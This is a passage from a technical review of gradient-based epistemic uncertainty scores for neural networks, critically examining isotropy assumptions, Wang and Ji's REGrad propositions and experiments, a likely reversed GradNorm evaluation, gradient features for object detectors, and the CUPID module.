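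Grünefeld and colleagues demonstrated this on points in a plane, using a classifier with 1,185 parameters. In the XOR problem, diagonally opposite quadrants belong to the same class. They trained the network on all the points but estimated one covariance from the upper half of the points and another from the lower half. Because the problem is symmetric, the ratio of average uncertainty in the upper half to that in the lower half should be about 1. It was 0.62 with the covariance from the upper points, 4.39 with the covariance from the lower points, and 1.45 with the isotropic estimate. On a problem with concentric rings, the corresponding ratios were 0.05, 19.10 and 1.06.

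The rings support the argument more clearly than XOR does. Grünefeld and colleagues describe the isotropic ratios as close to 1, but on XOR the isotropic estimate was off by a factor of 1.45, compared with 1.61 for the better of the two proxies.

In a second experiment, Grünefeld and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify forum posts from the 20 Newsgroups dataset into 20 subjects. They estimated covariances for the 15,380 parameters of its last layer and compared the uncertainty rankings these gave with the ranking from a covariance that pooled all their samples. The isotropic ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.979 with this reference (1 means an identical order). Rankings from covariances estimated on a single topic area, such as science or computing, reached 0.920 to 0.962, and the ranking from a representative sample of all four areas reached 0.984.

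Some of this agreement probably comes from how Grünefeld and colleagues built the reference. They used about 200 posts per covariance and added an isotropic prior. Unless they kept only the diagonal, a Fisher matrix estimated from at most about a thousand posts is zero in more than 14,000 of the 15,380 directions. In those directions the prior alone sets the covariance, which makes the reference isotropic there.

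Their argument about proxy data also applies only when the training data are unavailable. Anyone with a CIFAR-10 classifier can download the training images and estimate Σ from them.

The theoretical argument for isotropy uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along different directions in parameter space, and high curvature means that the data determine the parameters precisely along that direction. Large networks have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. To make the matrix invertible, practitioners add a damping constant λ to every eigenvalue μ, which makes the variance in each direction $1/(\mu + \lambda)$. In most directions this is almost exactly $1/\lambda$, as isotropy requires. Grünefeld and colleagues cite Kwon and colleagues (2023), who found that an iterative method for inverting the Hessian of a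 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the identity matrix.

But the few remaining directions may matter most. The Fisher matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian, is an average of products of gradients on the training data, so the gradients of familiar inputs tend to lie along its high-curvature directions. Suppose λ is 1 and a familiar input has a gradient of squared length 4 along a direction with μ = 99. Its variance is 4/(1 + 99) = 0.04. An unfamiliar input with a gradient of squared length 1 along a flat direction, where μ = 0, has variance 1. If we assumed isotropy, we would rate the familiar input as four times more uncertain than the unfamiliar one, although its variance is 25 times smaller.

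Training itself may remedy this. Grünefeld and colleagues cite a result by Smith and colleagues (2020) that stochastic gradient descent implicitly keeps the squared gradient norms of training examples small. If so, familiar inputs would have small gradients, and there would be less need for Σ to discount them. The strength of this effect in a given network has to be measured.

Grünefeld and colleagues also point to related tasks in which assuming isotropy has worked well. Zhdanov and colleagues (2025) improved out-of-distribution detection by replacing the Hessian in a Laplace approximation with the identity, and researchers who trace predictions back to training examples often leave out the Hessian too. But these tasks require only a useful ranking, not an accurate posterior variance, so success at them is weak evidence for isotropy. The detection results are especially weak evidence because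 Grünefeld and colleagues themselves reject out-of-distribution detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty.

### Tests against sampled posteriors

A more direct check is to compare the squared gradient norm with the posterior variance. Grünefeld and colleagues did this for small networks. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw many parameter settings from the posterior, calculated the variance of the predictions over these settings, and correlated it with $\|g\|^2$ at the trained parameters. In some cases they also tested a Laplace approximation, which keeps the first-order expansion but estimates Σ from the Hessian. The last column shows its correlation.

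| Problem | Model | Spearman, gradient norm | Spearman, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR | Small network | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, rings | Small network | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Several classes, clusters | Softmax regression | 0.97 | |
| Several classes, spirals | Small network | 0.91 | |
| Several classes, rings | Small network | 0.97 | |
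| Linear regression | 2 parameters | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear regression | 97 parameters | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In nonlinear regression, assuming isotropy is the main source of error. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 15,000 times the smallest, and accounting for this difference raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97.

The Hessian made almost no difference in classification, even where the correlation was low. The errors on XOR and the two-class rings must therefore come mostly from something both methods share, such as the expansion around a single parameter setting.

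Grünefeld and colleagues explain the similarity between the two methods by the sigmoid function at the output. With two classes and one logit z, the gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\, z$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ does not depend on Σ. It falls from 0.25 on the decision boundary to almost zero far from it, which can outweigh any difference in the rest of the formula. But $p(1-p)$ is a form of output confidence, so the high correlations in classification might mainly show that plausible networks disagree most near the boundary, where the trained network is also least confident. The paper's tables do not give the correlation between $p(1-p)$ alone and the sampled epistemic variance, which would show how much the gradient contributed.

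The theory predicts that isotropy should improve as networks grow. To test this, Grünefeld and colleagues trained nine models on the two-class rings, with between 12 and about a million parameters. The Pearson correlation with the sampled variance fell from 0.86 for the smallest model to 0.43 at 1,284 parameters, then rose to 0.74 for the largest. The Spearman correlation was more erratic, starting at 0.97, dropping to 0.68 at 1,284 parameters, rising to 0.82, dropping again to 0.66 at 17,412 and ending at 0.87.

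Monte Carlo sampling is too slow for larger models, so they repeated the study with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. This let them test networks with up to 67 million parameters, on an easier problem with four clusters of points. The Spearman correlation stayed at 0.96 or above throughout. The Pearson correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.64, recovered to 0.79 at 266,244 parameters, and then declined to 0.70 for the largest network.

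Grünefeld and colleagues call the trend monotonically improving, but it declines at the top of the range. The reference is also less independent than Monte Carlo sampling, because its Gaussian has no correlations between parameters and so already includes half of the isotropy assumption. They later applied the score to language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far more than the models in either study.

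### Wang and Ji's propositions

Wang and Ji reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They define the epistemic uncertainty of a trained network as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between its prediction and those of other plausible networks. Their first proposition is that, with unlimited training data, adding small isotropic Gaussian noise to the trained parameters reproduces the posterior. One could then sample plausible networks without using the training data.

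The proof starts from the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. As the number of examples N grows, the posterior of a well-behaved model approaches a Gaussian with covariance $F^{-1}/N$. This matrix shrinks to zero, and so does $\sigma^2 I$ if σ tends to zero. Their difference therefore vanishes, and Wang and Ji conclude that the two distributions become the same.

This last step does not follow. Two covariances can shrink to zero while keeping different shapes. If the variances 0.4 and 0.02 in the two-parameter example came from a thousand examples, a million examples would reduce them to about 0.0004 and 0.00002. The first would still be 20 times the second, and the isotropic ranking of inputs A and B would still be wrong. More data makes the posterior narrower and closer to a Gaussian but does not make it isotropic.

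The theorem's conditions are also a problem for neural networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so the posterior has many equally high peaks rather than the single peak of the Gaussian.

For a finite dataset D and d parameters, Wang and Ji bound the total variation distance between the posterior and the isotropic Gaussian. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, so it is never more than 1. The bound is

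$$D_{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\theta^*,\sigma^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\theta^*,-H^{-1})\big)} + c\,(c_3^2 + c_4)\frac{d^2}{|D|} + |c_3|\frac{d}{\sqrt{|D|}}$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log posterior, c is a fixed constant, and $c_3$ and $c_4$ depend on the log posterior's higher derivatives. The first term measures how far the posterior is from isotropic. For variances in a ratio of 20 to 1, this term is at least 0.65 for any choice of σ and any amount of data.

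The other two terms do shrink with more data, and Wang and Ji note that the bound converges well when |D| is much larger than d². But for CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, so d² is about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and would have to be over two billion times larger just to equal d². Even their MNIST network would need more than 200 billion images, since it has at least half a million parameters by the layer sizes they list. Unless $c_3$ and $c_4$ are extremely small, the bound is far above 1, so it gives no useful guarantee.

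Wang and Ji acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to meet. They argue that the assumptions need not hold strictly when datasets are reasonably large and training includes data augmentation, such as random crops and flips. But crops of the same photograph are not independent examples, and no realistic amount of augmentation would close a gap this large. Isotropic noise might still work well in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments rather than the theorem.

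A further proposition relates noise on the parameters to noise on the input. Any small change to the parameters usually has the same effect on the output as some small change to the input. That input change depends on the input itself, so isotropic noise on the parameters corresponds to input noise with a different covariance for each image. Wang and Ji instead add the same isotropic noise to every image.

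They also claim, in their fifth proposition, that ExGrad multiplied by a constant is an upper bound on the average divergence that small parameter changes cause. The proof keeps only the first-order term of the divergence, which is $-\sum_c p_c \nabla \log p_c \cdot \Delta\theta = -\sum_c \nabla p_c \cdot \Delta\theta$. Probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and this term is zero for every input. The proof therefore only establishes that ExGrad is not negative.

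The first term that does not vanish is the second-order one. Averaged over isotropic noise with variance σ², it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_c p_c\,\|\nabla_\theta \log p_c\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_c \frac{\|\nabla_\theta\, p_c\|^2}{p_c}$$

The same expression follows from a result by Toure and Stephens, who approximate mutual information by dividing each class probability's variance by its mean, summing over the classes, and halving the total. Substituting the delta method's variance $\sigma^2\|\nabla p_c\|^2$ gives the formula above. An isotropic posterior therefore leads to a gradient score with squared norms, but ExGrad does not square the norms. REGrad, which Wang and Ji propose, squares them but weights them by the square root of the probability.

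At the last layer, the sum simplifies to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|h\|_2^2 \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$$

The sum over classes is the aleatoric term that ExGrad also contains. So with an isotropic covariance and only last-layer gradients, the epistemic estimate is the aleatoric estimate multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. Only that length can add information about how unfamiliar an input is.

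### When the network is confidently wrong

Wang and Ji's remaining proposition is that the gradient of the network's log probability is zero at an input with enough training data around it. They infer that a gradient far from zero indicates an input the training data did not cover.

The proof considers a small neighbourhood with unlimited training examples, all with the same label y. Training maximises the likelihood of these examples, so their gradients add up to zero, and because the neighbourhood is small, each gradient must be close to zero. But if every label is y, the likelihood is highest when the network gives y a probability of 1. The prediction p then equals the target, so the gradient of $\log p_y$ is zero. This saturation, where one class has almost all the probability, makes the gradient vanish for any input that receives such a prediction.

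This creates two problems. The first affects familiar but ambiguous inputs, which the proof excludes by assuming a single label. A network that has learned that a smudged digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 has no epistemic uncertainty about it. The gradients for the two labels cancel on average, but neither is zero, so any score that takes the norm before averaging is still large.

The other problem is an unfamiliar input that the network confidently misclassifies. For two classes, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. It multiplies the gradient in every layer, so switching to earlier layers does not remove it. To score as high as an input at p = 0.5, an input at p = 0.999 would need a logit gradient about 250 times as long, or more than 60,000 times as large after squaring. Dividing each class's squared norm by its probability, as the second-order formula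 does, reduces the 60,000 to about 250.

Variance over the posterior has a similar limit. Toure and Stephens prove that if a class has average probability μ, the variance of its probability cannot exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, however much the logits disagree. But μ is an average over many plausible networks, so when they disagree about the class, μ moves away from 0 or 1 and the limit rises. A gradient score starts from the probability given by a single network, which can be 0.999 whatever the other networks would predict.

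Suppose one plausible network gives an unfamiliar symbol a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, a difference of 0.98. Their logits are 4.6 and −4.6, so the delta method, which expands the sigmoid to first order around the first network, predicts a difference of only 0.0099 × 9.2 = 0.09. This is eleven times too small, even though the calculation uses the exact change in the logit. Grünefeld and colleagues also assume that the trained network's prediction equals the average over the posterior, which they say is incorrect in practice. In this example the assumption is far off, because the first network predicts 0.99 and the average of the two is 0.50.

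Confident errors of this kind are common. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 ImageNet models with output scores such as the highest probability and the entropy. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the scores also accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution images on average (the FPR95). On photographs of striped textures, the scores did about as well as chance. For such images, a delta-method score can help only if the Jacobian is large enough to make up for the saturated output.

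GradNorm does not shrink when the output saturates, but it uses large gradients as a sign that an input is familiar, so the delta method does not justify it.

### Whether out-of-distribution detection is a fair test

Most researchers evaluate measures of epistemic uncertainty by how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, argues that an input from a source the network has never seen is the clearest case of ignorance, so a good measure should be higher for such an input than for normal ones. In its benchmark, evidential networks, which learn to output their own uncertainty, have a low AUROC, and the paper takes this as evidence that they represent epistemic uncertainty poorly. Wang and Ji test their score in the same way and state that epistemic uncertainty is higher where training data are sparse.

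Grünefeld and colleagues reject this inference, using a linear classifier as a counterexample. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the training data lie between 0 and 2, and two classifiers are equally plausible. Both have a slope of 4, with the boundary between the classes at 0.9 in one and 1.1 in the other. At x = 1, their probabilities for the class above the boundary are 0.60 and 0.40, which have a variance of about 0.01. At x = 100, far from all training data, both probabilities are practically 1, so the variance is practically zero. There is then practically no epistemic uncertainty at x = 100 under the Bayesian definition, and a detector based on it would miss this input even if it computed the uncertainty perfectly.

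The example depends on both classifiers agreeing on which class lies above the boundary. If there were so little data that even the sign of the slope was in doubt, the classifiers could disagree completely at x = 100.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) make the point more generally in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They imagine a learner with only two hypotheses, which give different predictions for every input. A few observations in one region are enough to rule out one hypothesis, which removes all epistemic uncertainty, even in regions without data.

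They then examined whether real network designs behave this way. An infinitely wide network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, whose posterior can be computed exactly for regression. Uncertainty rose away from the training data with a standard kernel based on the distance between inputs, but it did not follow the distribution of the data with kernels derived from common network architectures. Monte Carlo sampling of finite networks gave consistent results. If the exact posterior can be a poor detector, a higher AUROC does not show that a method approximates the posterior more closely.

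Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch should get worse with more data. With unlimited normal examples, the posterior collapses to a single parameter setting and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to the features of a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, its detection performance fell towards that of an ordinary network.

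This collapse need not happen in every model. In Young's example with two regions, data from one region do not change the uncertainty in the other. Li and colleagues, however, used a linear layer on fixed features, where every example constrains the same few weights. Whether epistemic uncertainty can signal unfamiliarity therefore depends on how much data from one region determine the model's predictions in another.

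The dispute is partly about what counts as missing knowledge. The linear classifiers are certain at x = 100 only because both assume that the boundary is a single point. Someone who doubted this assumption would be uncertain there. D'Angelo and Henning note that a posterior over parameters does not cover the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Users who want warnings about unfamiliar inputs usually want that possibility included.

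The alternatives to out-of-distribution detection also have limits. Comparing the scores with a sampled posterior tests the Bayesian definition directly, but this is feasible only for small networks, and the result depends on the prior the researcher chooses. Active learning tests whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. Researchers label the inputs with the highest scores, retrain the network and measure how much it improves. Wang and Ji ran such a test but reported no comparison with randomly chosen inputs, so their results cannot show that any of the scores selected better examples than chance.

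Whether a score approximates a posterior variance matters little for detecting fogged photographs or unknown objects, as long as it detects them better than output confidence does.

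## Turning gradients into a score: classes, layers and trained detectors

A ResNet-18's gradient for a single label is a list of 11 million numbers, and a network with ten classes has ten such lists for every input. Ranking inputs by uncertainty requires one number per input. Wang and Ji compute this number with a fixed formula that needs only the network and the input. Other researchers reduce the gradients to a few dozen features and train a small classifier to combine them, which requires labelled examples.

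### How REGrad works

Wang and Ji start from the gradient of $\log p_c$ for every class c. ExGrad multiplies the norm of each gradient by $p_c$. They argue that this lets a very probable class overshadow the others, whose gradients may show that a decision boundary is near. REGrad therefore uses the square root of the probability as the weight, and squares the Euclidean norm:

$$U(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sqrt{p_c}\; \|\nabla_\theta \log p_c\|_2^2$$

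For the confident input with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the predicted class contributes 49% of the ExGrad score at the last layer. Squaring the norms lowers this share to 8%, and the square-root weights lower it to 2%. The predicted class still has the largest weight, but its gradient is so short that the other two classes contribute almost the whole score.

This makes REGrad less vulnerable to saturation. With two classes, an input at p = 0.999 scores as high as one at p = 0.5 if its logit gradient is 3.3 times as long, whereas with ExGrad it would have to be 250 times as long. REGrad is therefore more likely than ExGrad to give a high score to an unfamiliar input that the network confidently misclassifies.

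The square root also makes the score more sensitive to how probability is spread among the unlikely classes. Suppose a network with 100 classes gives its top class a probability of 0.99. If one other class has the remaining 0.01, the last-layer REGrad score is $0.20\,\|h\|_2^2$. If the remainder is spread evenly over all 99 other classes, the score is $1.97\,\|h\|_2^2$, about ten times as high. ExGrad barely distinguishes the two cases. Some of REGrad's advantage over ExGrad could therefore come from better use of the output probabilities rather than from the gradients. Wang and Ji could have measured how much by including a baseline with REGrad's weights but without the gradients.

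REGrad then weights the layers by multiplying the squared norm for layer l by $e^{\lambda l}$, where l counts upwards from the input. Wang and Ji expect the deeper layers to be more informative, because they represent classes while the early ones represent edges and textures. With λ = 0.2, their value for CIFAR-10, each layer has 22% more weight than the one before. With λ = 0.4, their value for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), a layer ten places before the last has only 2% of the last layer's weight. Setting λ to zero weights all layers equally, and a very large λ gives nearly all the weight to the last one.

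The final step smooths the gradients. Wang and Ji make 100 copies of the input, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each, and average the gradients of the original and the copies before taking the norm. With $x_0$ as the original and N = 100, the full score is

$$U(x) = \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_c} \sum_{l} e^{\lambda l} \left\| \frac{1}{N+1} \sum_{i=0}^{N} \nabla_{\theta_l} \log p(c \mid x_i) \right\|_2^2$$

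Averaging removes isolated spikes, but it also shortens any gradient whose direction changes from copy to copy. If the gradients of unfamiliar inputs are especially erratic, this lowers their scores and makes them harder to detect. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

The full REGrad method is slow. When Wang and Ji timed the scores on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it took 76 seconds, compared with 35 for ExGrad, 19 for GradNorm and 3 for entropy. Part of the gap comes from their software, which processed one image at a time for the gradient scores and 32 at a time for the others. REGrad also needs a gradient for every class, so its running time grows with the number of classes, and Wang and Ji did not test it on more than 100.

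### Detecting unfamiliar images

Wang and Ji trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits and on house numbers, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100. They tested how well each score separates test images from the network's own dataset from images in another dataset. The other datasets include Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and LSUN (scenes). The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over three runs.

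| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Entropy | ExGrad | Input noise | Laplace | Full REGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 97.70 | 97.55 | 97.16 | 97.92 | 98.19 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 98.04 | 98.11 | 97.09 | 97.95 | 98.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 88.86 | 88.87 | 92.35 | 91.86 | 92.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 89.84 | 88.23 | 82.89 | 86.81 | 91.11 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 89.64 | 88.57 | 72.76 | 80.73 | 91.11 |
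| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 89.09 | 88.25 | 73.96 | 88.77 | 90.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 53.38 | 79.99 | 86.49 | 80.09 | 88.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 42.28 | 76.93 | 41.10 | 76.50 | 79.11 |

The "input noise" score uses no gradients and measures how much the prediction changes when noise is added to the image. The Laplace approximation covers only the last layer and, unlike the other scores, uses the training data.

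Entropy scores 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points below the full method on the first six pairs, with a small fraction of the computation. But it fails on the two CIFAR-100 pairs. It hardly separates CIFAR-100 images from house numbers, and it does worse than chance on LSUN, so the network tended to be more confident about unfamiliar scenes than about its own test images.

Both results come from the ResNet-152, so it is unclear how general this failure is. Wang and Ji also trained a vision transformer, a different kind of network, on CIFAR-100. With it, the full method reached 90.22% on house numbers, ahead of ExGrad's 85.47%. They did not report entropy for this network.

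The ablation adds the three steps one at a time:

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | House numbers vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExGrad | 88.87 | 79.99 | 88.57 |
| REGrad | 89.64 | 81.43 | 90.22 |
| With layer weights | 90.33 | 87.32 | 90.72 |
| With layer weights and noisy copies | 92.32 | 88.06 | 91.11 |

For the CIFAR-10 network, the noisy copies account for 2.0 of the 3.5 points gained over ExGrad. The input-noise score does just as well on this pair without computing any gradients, so the gain may come from the noise alone. But that score is erratic and drops to 41% for CIFAR-100 against LSUN. The full method's main strength is consistency, with the best AUROC on seven of the eight pairs and a gap of only 0.03 points on the other.

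For the CIFAR-100 network, the layer weights bring the largest gain. Using only the last layer keeps most of that gain, with an AUROC of 86.74% compared with 87.32% for the chosen λ. Since last-layer norms need no backward pass, a user could get most of the improvement over entropy with little extra computation. For the house-number network tested on CIFAR-10, however, the last layer alone reached 88.21%, slightly less than entropy.

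Wang and Ji present their method as needing no training or validation data, but they chose λ and the noise level by performance across their experimental tasks. Someone facing unknown kinds of abnormal input could not do this. The tuning probably gave only a small advantage, because the results change little with λ. On house numbers against CIFAR-10, the AUROC stays between 90.65% and 90.80% for λ from 0.25 to 0.35.

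All the unfamiliar images in these tests come from other datasets, so the tests do not measure how REGrad would perform on images corrupted by fog or blur.

### The reversed GradNorm scores

Wang and Ji also tested GradNorm and report a surprisingly low AUROC of 10.73% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. This is so far below chance that GradNorm must have separated the two groups well, but with the familiar images on the side that Wang and Ji counted as uncertain. Reversing the direction of the score gives an AUROC of 89.27%.

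One would expect this if Wang and Ji treated large gradients as a sign of uncertainty for every score, because Huang and colleagues designed GradNorm so that large gradients indicate familiar inputs. Wang and Ji state in their supplement that they tried both the L1 and the L2 norm and kept the better one. They do not state whether they took a high score to mean a familiar or an unfamiliar input, so the reversal is only an inference from the numbers.

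Another baseline in the same experiment, $\sum_c |p_c - 1/C|$, supports it. This is the output factor of GradNorm at the last layer, and it is largest for confident predictions. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 89.04%, so Wang and Ji must have counted small values of this score as uncertain.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | GradNorm as reported | GradNorm reversed | Output factor alone |
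|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 16.52 | 83.48 | 97.70 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 22.71 | 77.29 | 98.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 10.73 | 89.27 | 89.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 10.57 | 89.43 | 89.96 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 24.49 | 75.51 | 89.72 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 25.62 | 74.38 | 89.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 10.67 | 89.33 | 50.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 27.53 | 72.47 | 41.67 |

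For the CIFAR-10 network, the reversed scores agree with the output factor to within 0.6 points, so a score applied in the wrong direction is by far the most likely explanation. Wang and Ji claim an average improvement of 30% to 60% over a group of gradient scores that includes GradNorm. With GradNorm reversed, the full REGrad method is still better on seven of the eight pairs, but its lead on CIFAR-10 against house numbers is only 3 points. On CIFAR-100 against house numbers, reversed GradNorm would score higher, at 89.33% against 88.06% for REGrad.

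The CIFAR-100 results are harder to explain. The output factor barely helps detect house numbers there, so GradNorm's strong signal must involve the Jacobian. ExGrad uses the same Jacobian and also beats the output factor, but its gradients are larger for house numbers, whereas GradNorm's are smaller. The two scores can move in opposite directions because they multiply the Jacobian by different vectors, but Wang and Ji do not discuss this difference.

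On the vision transformer, GradNorm's reported AUROC was between 53% and 73%. If Wang and Ji read the score in the same direction there, unfamiliar images had larger gradients on that network, and reversing the score would make it worse than chance. Lee and colleagues' DenseNet showed the same behaviour. A user of GradNorm therefore needs some examples of abnormal data to check the direction on their own network.

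### Finding errors and choosing training examples

An uncertainty score can also help find wrong answers on ordinary test images. To test this, Wang and Ji sort the images by uncertainty and measure the accuracy among the most certain 10%, 20% and so on. They call this test uncertainty calibration, although it measures only how well the score ranks the images. They summarize the result as the relative area under the lift curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

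The full method averaged 0.904 over the four datasets, compared with 0.902 for entropy and 0.897 for ExGrad. On CIFAR-100, entropy was slightly ahead (0.863 against 0.858), but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Entropy therefore ranks the ResNet-152's errors on CIFAR-100 images as well as any other score, even though it does not distinguish those images from house numbers. GradNorm's values ranged from −2.81 to −1.00, which again suggests that Wang and Ji interpreted its direction wrongly.

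In the active-learning test, Wang and Ji first trained a small network on a few labelled images, from 20 for MNIST to 1,000 for CIFAR-100, then ran ten rounds of selection and retraining. Average accuracy across rounds and datasets was 48.83% for the full method, 47.11% for ExGrad and 46.03% for entropy.

Nearly four fifths of the lead over ExGrad comes from MNIST, where accuracy was 75.31% against ExGrad's 69.91%, with standard deviations of 3.48 and 2.21 points. On CIFAR-10 the two were almost equal, at 39.28% and 39.20%. GradNorm's overall average was 46.05%, almost the same as entropy's. If GradNorm selected the images with the most confident predictions, as the reversal implies, and entropy selected those with the least confident, choosing by confidence made little difference in this test.

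### Training a classifier on gradient features

A fixed formula has to specify in advance which gradients matter and in which direction, whereas a trained classifier can learn both from examples. In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues used this approach for networks that draw a box around each object in an image, name its class and score how likely the box is to be correct.

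Riedlinger and colleagues wanted an uncertainty estimate for each predicted box. But all boxes depend on the same parameters, so an ordinary gradient describes the image as a whole. They therefore treat one predicted box at a time as if it were the only correct label. If they compared this label with the detector's entire output, the gradient would mostly reflect the need to unlearn all the other boxes, including correct ones. So they compare it only with candidate boxes, which are those that have the same class as the chosen box, overlap with it enough and score high enough. These are usually near-duplicates that the detector would discard. The gradient then measures how much the network would have to change for the candidates to match the chosen box.

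One method for object detectors calculates a separate gradient for each part of the loss, such as class or position, in each of the last two layers. It reduces each gradient to six numbers: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, L1 norm and L2 norm. YOLOv3, a common detector, has six gradients and therefore 36 features per box.

A gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, learns from these features whether a box is correct. The gradients in its name are unrelated to the detector's gradients. Riedlinger and colleagues trained and tested the model with ten-fold cross-validation on Pascal VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, and on KITTI, a set of street scenes. The table gives the AUROC for separating YOLOv3's correct boxes from its false ones.

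| Features | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own score | 90.68 | 82.97 | 96.53 |
| All class probabilities | 93.81 | 82.91 | 97.07 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 96.72 | 89.04 | 97.60 |
| Ensemble of five detectors | 96.87 | 88.97 | 97.98 |
| MetaDetect | 95.78 | 87.16 | 98.23 |
| Gradients, L2 norms only | 94.76 | 86.05 | 97.31 |
| Gradients, all features | 95.80 | 88.07 | 98.04 |
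| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 97.66 | 91.14 | 98.56 |
| The same three and gradients | 97.95 | 91.65 | 98.74 |

MetaDetect uses the detector's complete output for a box, including the discarded near-duplicates. The gradient features perform about as well as MetaDetect and nearly as well as the ensemble. Using all six summaries instead of the L2 norm alone adds 0.7 to 2.0 points, so the norm loses useful information.

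The last two rows test whether gradients contain information that the other methods miss. Adding gradients to an already strong combination raises the AUROC by 0.2 to 0.5 points, which is small but well beyond the variation between folds. The gain is clearer in predicting how well a box overlaps with the true object, where the share of variance explained rises from 69.4% to 72.3% on Pascal VOC and from 54.1% to 56.1% on COCO.

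In safety-critical uses, small gains can prevent many errors. The KITTI test set contains 1,152 pedestrians. If a detector is allowed to miss about 100 of them, adding gradients to the combined features removes about 100 more false alarms, for a total of about 250 fewer than with the detector's own score.

Gradients add less when the detector is better. Riedlinger and colleagues also tested Cascade R-CNN, one of the strongest detectors at the time. On COCO, the detector's own score reached 94.11%, while the gradient features reached 93.97%. Combining gradients with MetaDetect still gave 94.78%, compared with 94.10% for MetaDetect alone.

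The method is also much faster than REGrad, partly because it needs only one label per box, while REGrad computes a gradient for every class. On KITTI, YOLOv3 processed 43 images per second without uncertainty estimates, 35 with last-layer gradients, 31 with dropout and 9 with the ensemble. Riedlinger and colleagues saved time on this dataset by ignoring boxes with a score below 0.0001.

Despite the paper's title, these experiments do not isolate epistemic uncertainty. A false box can result from missing knowledge, but also from a blurred or ambiguous object. Riedlinger and colleagues prove that wrong predictions have larger gradients on average than correct ones exactly when gradient size correlates with the error rate, which includes errors from both causes. They did not test out-of-distribution images, partly because researchers have not agreed on what the term means for object detection.

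A trained classifier may also fail on abnormal data that differ from its training examples, as Oberdiek and colleagues' small network did. Lee and AlRegib added unfamiliar inputs to the training data, but this requires the user to know which kinds to include.

### CUPID

*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) inserts an extra module between two layers of an existing network and trains it to compute uncertainty, leaving the original network unchanged. The module uses no parameter gradients, but Xu and Fan justify it with Wang and Ji's propositions and test the same idea, that a network's predictions should be stable for familiar inputs.

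The module receives the activations m at the chosen layer and produces an altered version m′. The rest of the network turns m into the ordinary prediction ŷ and m′ into a second prediction ŷ′. On the training data, the module learns to change the activations as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same, by minimising

$$\|\hat y - \hat y'\|_1 - \lambda_1 \|m' - m\|_1$$

For a new input, the epistemic estimate is the difference between the two predictions, $\|\hat y - \hat y'\|_1$. A change in the activations that is harmless for familiar inputs may alter the prediction for an unfamiliar one. To first order, the difference is $\|J\,(m'-m)\|_1$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. A second branch of the module estimates aleatoric uncertainty by predicting how large the error on each input will be, so training it requires correct labels.

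The theory behind the epistemic estimate is weak. It relies on Wang and Ji's propositions, including the claim that the posterior becomes isotropic. Xu and Fan also contradict themselves by interpreting a large value for the largest harmless change as high epistemic uncertainty in one part of their appendix and as a sign that the network is confident in another.

The experiments are more encouraging. Xu and Fan added CUPID to a ResNet-18 that detects glaucoma in photographs of the retina, and measured how well it recognises images from other sources. PAPILA and ACRIMA are also collections of retinal photographs for glaucoma detection, but they differ in contrast, colour or cropping. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

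| Score | PAPILA | ACRIMA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, epistemic | 87.7 | 97.8 | 89.8 |
| CUPID, aleatoric | 37.9 | 71.7 | 98.3 |
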